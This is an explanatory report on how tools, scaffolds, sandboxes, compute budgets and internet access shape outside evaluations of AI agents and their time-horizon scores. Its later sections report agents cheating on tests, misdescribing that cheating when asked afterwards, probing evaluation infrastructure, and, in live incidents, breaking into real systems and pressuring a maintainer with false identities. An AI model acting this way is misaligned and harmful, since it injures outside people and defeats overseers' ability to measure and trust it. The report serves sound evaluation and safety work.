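# Tools, Scaffolding and Compute Budgets in External Evaluations of AI Agents

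## What an agent evaluation consists of and who sets its limits

An agent evaluation tests how much an AI system can do on its own over many steps. A language model by itself only turns text into text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a program that carries out its commands and feeds back the results. It can then write and debug software, search through files or probe a computer network without a person directing each move. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give developing biological or nuclear weapons and self-replicating outside human control as examples of dangerous things an agent might do alone, and note that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities.

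A developer has a stake in the results of its own tests, so outside organisations test its models too. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how well agents carry out long technical tasks, including AI research, and informs the public about the risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and focuses on national-security risks. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from its overseers. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models attack and defend computer systems.

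Each of these evaluators has to decide which tools the agent may use during the test, how much text it may use, and how many hours it may take. These choices affect the score, sometimes a great deal, and the easiest way to see where they apply is to follow one attempt at one task.

### One run from prompt to score

Kwa and colleagues describe one task in which the agent must write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The agent has to infer the unstated conversion rules from examples. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes. The sequence below is typical of agent tests, but its details are invented.

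The evaluator's software creates a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that holds the example files and nothing of value. The scaffold, which is the program around the model, then sends the model a prompt containing the task statement and a list of tools, here a command line and a "submit" function. The model replies with text that may include reasoning, along with a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the instruction for it, such as a command to print the first example file. The model executes nothing itself, so the scaffold reads the line, runs the command inside the sandbox, adds the output to the transcript and calls the model again.

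This new call has to contain everything that has happened so far, because the model's only record of earlier calls is the text it receives. With the file's contents now in the transcript, the model requests another example, drafts a script, runs it, gets an error message and corrects the mistake. Perhaps forty calls in, the output matches the examples and the model calls the submit function. The scaffold ends the loop, and a scoring program runs the script on files the agent never had and records a pass or a fail.

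A run can also end because the agent reaches a limit, which usually counts as a failure. Agents reach limits sooner than the length of their work suggests, because each call to the model re-reads the transcript so far. Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average somewhat less than a word. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is only 40,000 tokens long after forty steps, but the forty calls together read 820,000. If the budget includes input tokens, most of what it counts is re-reading. Longer runs can also exceed the context window, the most text a model can take in at one call. Many scaffolds deal with this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary.

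### Who decides what

The parts of the configuration, and the party that normally controls each, are these.

| Part | What it does | Who normally sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text and the tool calls | The developer, who chooses the version and the safeguards on it |
| Scaffold | Prompts the model, runs its tool calls, manages its memory, ends the run | The evaluator, who may borrow the developer's own |
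| Tools | Let the agent act: command line, file editor, web browser | The evaluator |
| Sandbox | Isolates the agent; fixes its hardware, software and network reach | The evaluator |
| Token budget | Caps the tokens used in one run | The evaluator, out of the developer's total allowance |
| Running time | Caps the duration of one run | The evaluator, within the developer's rate limits and access window |
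| Number of runs | Repeats each task, since results vary | The evaluator, out of the same allowance |

The table lists more items for the evaluator, but the developer's are more basic. A developer typically keeps an unreleased model on its own servers and lets the evaluator send requests to it. The developer can therefore decide how many requests per minute to answer, how many tokens to supply, whether the evaluator may read the model's reasoning, and when access ends (the period up to then is the access window). METR acknowledges that AI companies have provided it with access and tokens.

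The lower rows of the table also trade off against one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, six for each task. If a developer granted two billion tokens for it, each run could use two million on average. An evaluator who thought each run should have eight million would have to drop three-quarters of the tasks or repeats, or ask for more tokens.

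The developer of a model that anyone can download has little control over how it is evaluated, but METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and retains none of the private test material. Hosts differ in how much context they allow and how far they compress the model's numbers to save money, so the same model can be weaker at one host than at another.

### What a pass proves and what a failure proves

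If the agent passes and the scorer is sound, the model can do the task, because it did so in at least one configuration. METR checks for ways this inference can go wrong, chiefly reward hacking, where the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the work. Models that have memorised a solution from their training data cause a similar problem.

A failure proves much less than a success. The model may lack the skill, or the budget may have been too small, a tool broken or the prompt misleading. Let S(m, c) be the success rate of model m under configuration c. The evaluator measures S for one or a few configurations, but risk depends on the largest value of S over all the configurations that a user, a thief or the developer's own staff could realistically assemble. Apart from sampling error, an honest score cannot exceed that maximum, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do. But the claim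 a developer wants to make for safety purposes, that the model cannot do something, is an upper bound.

In guidelines from March 2024, METR gave three reasons for aiming at the upper bound of a model's ability. Someone may improve the model after the test, by further training or better prompting, especially if the model leaks or its developer publishes it. A widely available model will have many users who each try something different. And a developer could tune a model to fail the test's particular tasks without removing the underlying ability, which is harder to do if the evaluator actively tries to draw that ability out.

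Capability elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools, scaffold and budget under which a model performs best. The search can never cover every configuration, so an upper bound on capability always rests partly on judgement. METR sorts the remaining failures into spurious and real ones. A spurious failure comes from the test setup and has an easy fix that would help on almost any task. METR advises fixing the problem and rerunning the task, or counting the run as a success. The causes it lists include wrongly set token or time limits, stalls due to rate limits, and a sandbox tighter than the evaluator intended. A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may misunderstand a technical concept or lose track of information from earlier in the run.

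Running out of tokens can be a spurious failure, a tradeoff or a real failure. METR treats the cut-off as spurious if the evaluator set the limit by mistake. If an agent runs out because it carefully checks every step, METR calls this a tradeoff, since the same care helps on other tasks. If an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much of the budget each approach will use, the failure is real. All three cases would score zero, so one has to read the transcripts to tell them apart. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

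Even with a flawless setup, the number of runs limits what evaluators can conclude from an agent's failure. An agent with a 30% chance of passing a task will fail all six of six runs about 12% of the time. A 30% chance is high for a dangerous task, since an attacker can usually try again.

### Elicitation and ordinary benchmarking

Benchmarks rank models, so it seems fair to give every model the same prompt, scaffold and budget. But a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another, so identical conditions can hinder elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, resolves part of this conflict by separating scoring from the conditions under which models produce their answers. Under the guidance, scoring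 should always be the same for every model, but how strictly to standardise the conditions depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

The Network adds that elicitation does not always aim for maximum performance. Someone who wants to know how a product will behave in ordinary use should elicit ordinary performance. Whatever the aim, evaluators should tune the setup on one set of tasks and report results on another, because a scaffold fitted closely to the test tasks inflates the score, which then can't be treated as a lower bound on the agent's capability.

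METR gives all models the same tasks and scorers, but it picks a scaffold for each model, adjusts it on a small development set, and checks afterwards whether the token budget was sufficient. Its results compare models that have each had a reasonable chance to perform well. The conditions are less uniform than a benchmark's, but the results are a better guide to risk.

### The time horizon

METR reports those results as a time horizon, a number that comes up throughout the debate about agent tests. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. This length describes the task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person.

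METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which a single very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. The agent then attempts each task several times. When a task is scored on a scale, Kwa and colleagues convert the score to pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance.

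The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. METR (2026) sets out the formula, which simplifies to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit consists in finding the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

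$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

so that the 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/*β*).

For an invented example, take an agent that attempts six unrelated tasks, six times each.

| Human time | Passes out of 6 | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 66% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 34% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 11% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 3% |

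The best fit has *h* at about 85 minutes and *β* at about 2, so the 50% horizon is about 85 minutes and the 80% horizon is 85 × (1/4)^(1/2), or about 42 minutes. Suppose someone then reads the transcripts and finds that a mistaken token limit stopped two of the two-hour runs and one of the four-hour runs just short of a correct answer. Counting those three runs, out of 36, as passes raises the 50% horizon to about two hours, an increase of more than 40% with no change to the model.

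Spurious failures on easy tasks can raise an agent's 50% time horizon. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 Anthropic model, by marking every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

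Real agents have flatter curves than the invented one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a *β* between roughly 0.8 and 1. An agent's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can also be far from even. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

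METR's time horizon estimates are least certain at the high end. When METR (2026) released its enlarged task suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), in which two Berkeley statisticians refitted METR's data, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

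In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers, rather than a program, scored the designs and judged none of them useful.

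## Code execution, tools and the sandbox

A time horizon compares an agent with people, and METR times those people as they work on computers with ordinary programs installed. An agent whose sandbox lacks one of those programs may fail a task it could otherwise do.

### What an agent needs in order to act

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, includes tools for running shell commands and Python, editing text, searching the web and operating a desktop computer. Tests of dangerous abilities usually need several of these tools and a few other things.

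| What the agent has | What it cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Shell (a command line) | Run programs, inspect a system, check whether a fix worked |
| Python or a compiler | Execute the code it writes |
| File reading and editing | Change an existing body of software |
| Persistent state between steps | Any work that builds on earlier work, such as installing a server and then configuring it |
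| Package installation | Tasks that need a library the evaluator did not foresee |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | Train a sizeable model, or measure how fast one runs, in a reasonable time |
| Cyber tools such as debuggers and network scanners | Take apart a program without its source code, or map a network before attacking it |
| A way to submit | Score on a task that ends with handing in an answer, even after solving it |

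The rows overlap, since an agent with a shell can use it to read and edit files, though clumsily. Persistent state has no such substitute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shell and Python for software and mathematics benchmarks, where files have to survive from one step to the next. For medical and general-knowledge questions, which a model can answer without tools, the agents could only submit an answer.

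METR says its RE-Bench tasks, which test AI research skills, require experimentation and efficient use of computing resources. Without a GPU, an agent could still write a plausible training script, but it often could not find out whether the script improved anything.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) used a container for cyber tasks that ran Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, with a Bash shell and Python. Their agents attempted 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into or taking apart a system to find a hidden string.

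An evaluator can also leave a tool out on purpose. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a cyber test whose sandbox has no compiler, Python or internet connection. The agent sends candidate inputs to a server, which runs them against two builds of the target program and returns the output. With build tools, the agent could test candidates privately, and the number of submissions would no longer measure its strategy. This design is sensible for studying strategy, but a low score is poor evidence about an attacker who has a compiler. The restriction was also incomplete on one task, where the archive of source files still contained a built copy of the target, and 27 of 36 runs executed it.

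If models can install packages, evaluators don't have to guess everything each task will need. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a single sandbox image of about 1.1 gigabytes that is used for all of its tasks, with the models installing anything else they need while they work. Installing packages generally requires a connection to a package server or a local copy of one.

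Submission rules also affect scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting agents submit repeatedly raised scores on every benchmark they tried. METR reminds its agents to submit when they are about to run out of tokens, and some models' scores jump at that point, presumably because the agents had done the work but not submitted it.

A tool may also not work as the model expects. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, give two examples. An editing tool may replace every occurrence of a function call when the model meant to replace only one, or the scaffold may shorten a long output and cut the line that reports a failed test. Their scaffold rejects ambiguous edits with an explanation, and trims long outputs in the middle because test results tend to come at the end.

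### What the developer's interface allows

Evaluators send requests to an unreleased model through the developer's API, an interface for other programs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that developers build tool calling into certain API formats. The developer therefore partly decides what counts as a valid tool call, and models do best with the formats used in their training. Gupta and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT models work best when they edit code through a command called apply_patch, which expects changes in a particular layout. xAI's Grok 4.20 did badly with one tool for both viewing and editing files, but improved when the researchers split it into separate operations, although the split added no new functions.

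Some models do not call tools reliably. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts by agents built on nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The instructions told the agents to call a tool on every turn, and two of them did so less than half the time.

A missing API feature can increase the number of tokens a test uses. When METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had to use the Responses API, which has no setting for requesting several alternative replies at once. To get four candidates for the next step, a scaffold must therefore send the transcript four times. With a 100,000-token transcript, one step uses 400,000 input tokens instead of 100,000. METR's scaffold did use more tokens per action, so METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest until then. The larger budget probably made up for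 the missing feature, since the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million tokens.

Evaluators may be unable to use their best tests on a model if its developer stores the data they send. They keep many tasks private so that models cannot memorise the answers in training. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), AISI's rules for new tests, requires a unique string in each test's files so that AISI can later detect whether the test has ended up in training data. Under zero data retention, a developer undertakes not to store what the evaluator sends. OpenAI gave METR access to a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with visible reasoning, but without zero data retention.

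METR used that access for only three sets of tasks, 81 transcripts in all, and did not say why. Privacy is a likely reason, though time was also short. Its search of the model's reasoning for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) covered only those 81 transcripts, while its check for cheating covered 385 runs. METR said it hoped to analyse reasoning across its main tests in future.

A developer's safety filters also apply to evaluators unless the developer switches them off. In AISI's cyber tests, one agent triggered its provider's policy detector in 30% of attempts, and another refused the task in 10%. The filters can also stop work that looks harmless. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) set agents 20 tasks in optimising the software that trains and runs AI models. Anthropic's API ended Claude Opus 5.5's attempts at ten of them with a notice about possible policy violations, so Claude's averages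 cover only the other ten. Counting the blocked tasks as failures would have lowered Claude's score further, and neither score would show what the model could do with the filter off. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version from OpenAI, presumably one without such filters, along with access to the model's raw reasoning.

### How sandbox hardware changes scores

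Two evaluators with the same model, tools and tasks can get different scores because their machines differ. Compiling a large program or running its tests can take more memory than the sandbox allows. The system then kills the process, and the agent has to work around a limit that the task's author never intended.

Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) measured how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 hard command-line tasks, each with its own limits on processors, memory and time. The most generous setup scored 6 percentage points higher than the tightest, a difference of about five tasks. If resources made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Anthropic began investigating after noticing that its scores didn't match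 the public leaderboard and that about 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors unrelated to the model.

Chance alone can also move scores by up to about six points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran agents 60,000 times on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. An evaluator who runs each task once could easily mistake a hardware effect for noise, or noise for a hardware effect.

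Gupta and colleagues removed both the memory and the time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the share of tasks solved rose by roughly 5–10% across models. Because they lifted both limits together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra memory alone.

More resources do not always raise an agent's score. *TideSand* (2026) compares sandboxes that each have reserved hardware with sandboxes that share it according to use, and finds that sharing raised some final scores and lowered others. It also ran ten tool calls ten times each under three allocations of processors and memory. With less of either, the calls ran slower and their timing varied more. This variation matters most for machine-learning research tasks, where the agent may be trying to make a program faster. If another sandbox is using the processor while the agent times its program, a change that speeds the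 program up can appear to slow it down.

Sandbox software is another source of differences between evaluations. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that two common systems, Docker and Daytona, differ in how they isolate files, enforce memory limits and connect the agent to the scoring program. They also audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28. In eight of those, the problem was in the environment, mostly because the task writers had based resource limits on their own usage and made them too tight.

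Buchanan and colleagues raised those limits until a known correct solution had at least 1.5 times the resources it needed. They stopped there because they consider the limits part of the task's intended difficulty. An evaluator looking for the upper bound of a dangerous ability has less reason to stop there, since an attacker can rent a bigger machine. Terminal-Bench 4.0's method suits that purpose better. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample spare capacity, then chose a setting at which the limits no longer affected the scores.

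### Tasks that assume what the agent lacks

Faults of this kind appeared in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some failures looked genuine. Others came from tasks that had ambiguous instructions or required something the environment should have let the agent do but didn't. A task might, for example, require looking at a window on a screen when the agent has only a command line. Buchanan and colleagues describe a real case of ambiguity in Terminal-Bench, where the scorer required a database file to remain byte-for-byte unchanged but the instructions never mentioned this.

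METR identified seven problem tasks and recalculated the 50% time horizon without them, which raised it by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result and called the recalculation "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failures.

An invented suite of 100 tasks shows how the bias works. Eighty of the tasks are sound, and the agent solves 40 of them, so its true success rate is 50%. Ten are impossible because a tool is missing, and it fails them all. The last ten have lenient scorers, and it passes them all. The raw score is 50 out of 100, which matches the true rate. A reviewer who reads only the failures drops the ten impossible tasks, which raises the score to 50 out of 90, or 56%. Every removal was justified, but the score is now further from the true rate. Reviewers who look for faulty tasks among the failures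 will probably also excuse a few genuine failures.

METR did check for one kind of false pass. An automated monitor flagged 27 of the 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14. METR scored those 14 as failures, which lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes. The main figure includes this correction but still counts the seven tasks, and dropping them would raise it. This is the less cautious combination for a claim that a model is safe. To its credit, METR also published the alternatives. Counting the cheating as success and dropping the seven tasks gave about 5 hours 15 minutes.

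Two things limit the damage to METR's conclusions. First, dropping the same seven tasks for GPT-5 raised that model's horizon by about 28% as well, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. Second, METR's safety argument relied on a worst-case forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes for the following April, well below the 20-hour upper bound that it still considered low-risk. Adding 28% to the forecast gives roughly 17 hours, which is still under the bound but uncomfortably close to it.

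Discarding runs can distort the estimate much more when the model is near the top of the suite's range. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no runs left. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

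### Checking tools and tasks

An evaluator can avoid the bias by finding faulty tasks before the model under test attempts them. For this purpose, AISI's standard requires every custom tool or scorer to have unit tests, which run the code with known inputs and check the output. It also requires test developers to fix the version of every software dependency, so that an update doesn't break a task. The standard recommends asking a specialist how they would do the task. Experts often have their own tools and processes, and an evaluator who doesn't know about them may severely underestimate the abilities of an agent that lacks them.

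*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) advises test builders to clear everything left over from earlier tasks out of the sandbox and to keep the answers out of the agent's reach. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for GPUs, left correct answers in the GPU's memory, where agents could read them. The paper also recommends looking at outliers in a pilot run. If agents keep failing the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks assessed in the paper had flaws in how they set up the tasks.

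The most direct way to test a task is to have someone solve it in the same sandbox with the same tools. AISI requires proof that a person or a leading model has completed at least one example from each category of a test. This can catch a broken setup, but it may miss a single faulty task within a category. Zhu and colleagues recommend an oracle solver, a program that carries out a known correct solution and is practical to run on every task. Buchanan and colleagues could catch tasks that had broken since release by rerunning such solutions. They found that 12 of the 28 defective tasks had broken because an outside package or website had changed.

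An oracle solver shows that the scorer accepts one solution, but not that it accepts other correct ones. A mismatch between instructions and scorer was the most common defect in the audit, affecting 16 tasks. Successes by different models help check for this problem because the models tend to try different approaches. METR constructed a composite agent by taking the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, far above that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so many of the tasks that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed were solvable. However, the composite benefits from picking the luckiest result on each task.

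Faults that get past these checks usually leave traces in the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues, drawing on published analyses, report that errors in using tools account for more than half of failures in some tests, and that adding missing tools often raises performance by over 10%. Dubois and colleagues suggest searching for messages such as "command not found", which can mean that the sandbox lacks a program, and "permission denied". Simple searches miss a lot, as they found when they used a list of keywords to look for refusals, which the models had phrased in too many different ways. AISI's software can instead have a language model read each transcript and judge whether a misconfigured environment stopped the agent. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* urges evaluators to develop these practices and tools together.

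Automatic review still needs human checking. Buchanan and colleagues built an AI auditor that examined tasks, past transcripts and user complaints. The maintainers ended up repairing only 57% of the tasks it flagged, and it missed 29% of the tasks they repaired. Dubois and colleagues advise reading a sample of passes as well as failures, including successes that took suspiciously few steps. This can reveal lenient scorers and leaked answers, which METR's review of failed runs could not find.

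## Internet access during tests

An agent with an internet connection may look up a published solution to its task, and it can reach other people's computers. Without a connection, it may fail because it can't open a manual that any real user could open in seconds. Evaluators can choose from several settings between a sealed sandbox and an open one, and they can combine them.

| Setting | How it works | What the evaluator can measure | What it hides |
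|---|---|---|---|
| No network | The sandbox has no route to the outside | Skill with the programs in the sandbox and the knowledge in the model | What the agent could do with a manual or a missing library |
| Local mirror | The evaluator copies packages and documents to a server that the sandbox can reach | Ordinary technical work, including installing software the task's author did not foresee | Skill at finding material that nobody thought to copy |
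| Proxy with an approved list | A program between the sandbox and the internet forwards requests to listed sites and drops the rest | Work with current downloads and documentation | Anything the agent would have done on other sites |
| Simulated services | The evaluator builds imitation websites, mail servers or company networks | Attacks, fraud and other acts that would harm a real target | How real people and real defences would respond |
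| Live access with logging | The agent uses the open internet and the evaluator records the traffic | Performance under a real user's conditions | How much the agent worked out and how much it found |

An agent can download from a mirror, but nothing the agent uploads reaches anyone outside. Most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that broke when an outside package or website changed would probably have kept working with a mirror, because its contents stay the same from month to month.

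A proxy approves whole sites, so it can let through actions the evaluator wants to prevent. For example, a code-hosting site that supplies libraries also lets visitors open accounts, post messages and propose changes to other people's software. Because web traffic is encrypted, the proxy can normally identify only the site the agent is contacting. To allow reading but block posting, the evaluator has to make the proxy decrypt the traffic, and some programs will not connect through a proxy that does this.

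With simulated services, an evaluator can let an agent send a fraudulent email to an invented employee and see what happens. The result depends on how the evaluator has the employee behave. The agent will look more dangerous than it is if the employee opens every attachment, and harmless if the employee opens none.

Live internet access makes it less clear what a test measures, and logs only partly fix this. An agent on the open internet can consult another AI service or borrow computing power, in which case its token budget no longer covers everything it uses. Logging also doesn't prevent the agent from using these resources during the run.

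### Why evaluators grant live access

Until the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents needed to download tools and that a capable human attacker would be online. The second reason matters because a safety test has to estimate what an agent could do in the worst realistic configuration. If that configuration includes a web browser, a score from a sealed sandbox may be much too low.

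Online documentation matters most for recent software. A model's training data ends at a certain date, so without internet access the model may write code for an old version of a library and be unable to find out why it fails. Other tasks require actions on the internet, such as renting a server or copying software to a remote machine. A sealed sandbox cannot test these unless the evaluator simulates the services involved.

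### Answers found online

Benchmarks are unusually easy to look up because their makers publish the questions, and other people post solutions, discuss them and upload copies of the data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates three levels at which this material can reach an agent during a test. The first is benchmark metadata leakage, in which a search returns addresses that contain the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. The agent has not yet opened a page, but its search is already leading to the test instead of the subject. The second level is question-context leakage. The third is explicit answer leakage, in which the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer and can simply copy it.

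Evaluators can find explicit answers by searching the logs for them, and can discard the runs where they appear. Metadata leakage is harder to judge, because an agent may see a benchmark's name in search results and still do the work honestly.

A few copied answers can greatly change an agent's measured time horizon if they fall on long tasks. The invented agent from the first section attempted six tasks six times each, failed every attempt at the eight-hour task, and had a 50% time horizon of about 85 minutes. If someone posted a solution to the eight-hour task online and the agent used it to pass all six attempts, the refitted curve would put the 50% horizon at about seven hours. The 80% horizon would fall from 42 minutes to about 20, because the curve would be much flatter. A larger suite would dilute the effect, but suites tend to have few very long tasks, and those tasks largely determine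 the horizon of a strong model.

An agent that copies a published solution to a benchmark task has shown that it can search, which is rarely what the test is for. Looking up a known flaw in widely used software is a real ability, and an attacker would use it too. But the write-up of a benchmark task exists because the benchmark exists, and an actual target has no such page.

### How often agents break the rules

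Looking up the answer is one of several shortcuts that can invalidate a score. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) measures how often agents attempt such shortcuts in AISI's capture-the-flag tests. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. An action can meet this definition without any intent to deceive. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat.

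A language model read the full record of each run and marked any cheating it found. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples that staff had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. Because it misses some cases, the rates are lower bounds.

All five models that AISI tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted to cheat in some runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Each model had 475 runs, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8% (37). More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI therefore thinks cheating depends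 substantially on how a developer trained the model, not just on raw ability.

These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish, and to the best of their knowledge no model has got away with cheating in those results. The figures cover several common forms of cheating, including searching online for solutions, attacking the machine on which the agent was running, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The last two need no outside connection, so a sealed sandbox would remove only part of the problem.

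Asking models about their actions afterwards did not reliably expose the cheating, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed. Their written reasoning helped little more. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any about the action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

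In one case, AISI had misconfigured a test, making it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The agent did no damage and obtained no information, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

### Effects on real systems

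A week after AISI published that analysis on 21 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Agents working on one cyber challenge had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI had run the challenge 122 times using seven models on two simulated networks, with the internet open and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten of those runs, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

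Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is a poor guide to what the model would do elsewhere, because all the runs attempted the same hard challenge and one agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

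Earlier runs also influenced later ones. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Repeated runs measure a success rate only if each attempt starts fresh, and wiping the sandbox between runs does not remove what agents have left on the internet.

AISI chose to give its agents internet access, whereas some of Anthropic's had it by mistake. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems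 of three real organisations. All six runs took place in test environments run by Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The prompt made the problem worse, and Anthropic thinks one that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Cyber tests often include realistic details, so Claude could not infer from a realistic target that it had left the exercise. In one case the invented company shared its name with a real website. Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising in its reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, then returned to the view that everything was simulated. A research prototype stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but it had already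 broken in. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

An earlier search had missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, in an environment built by the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests, and found nothing else as severe.

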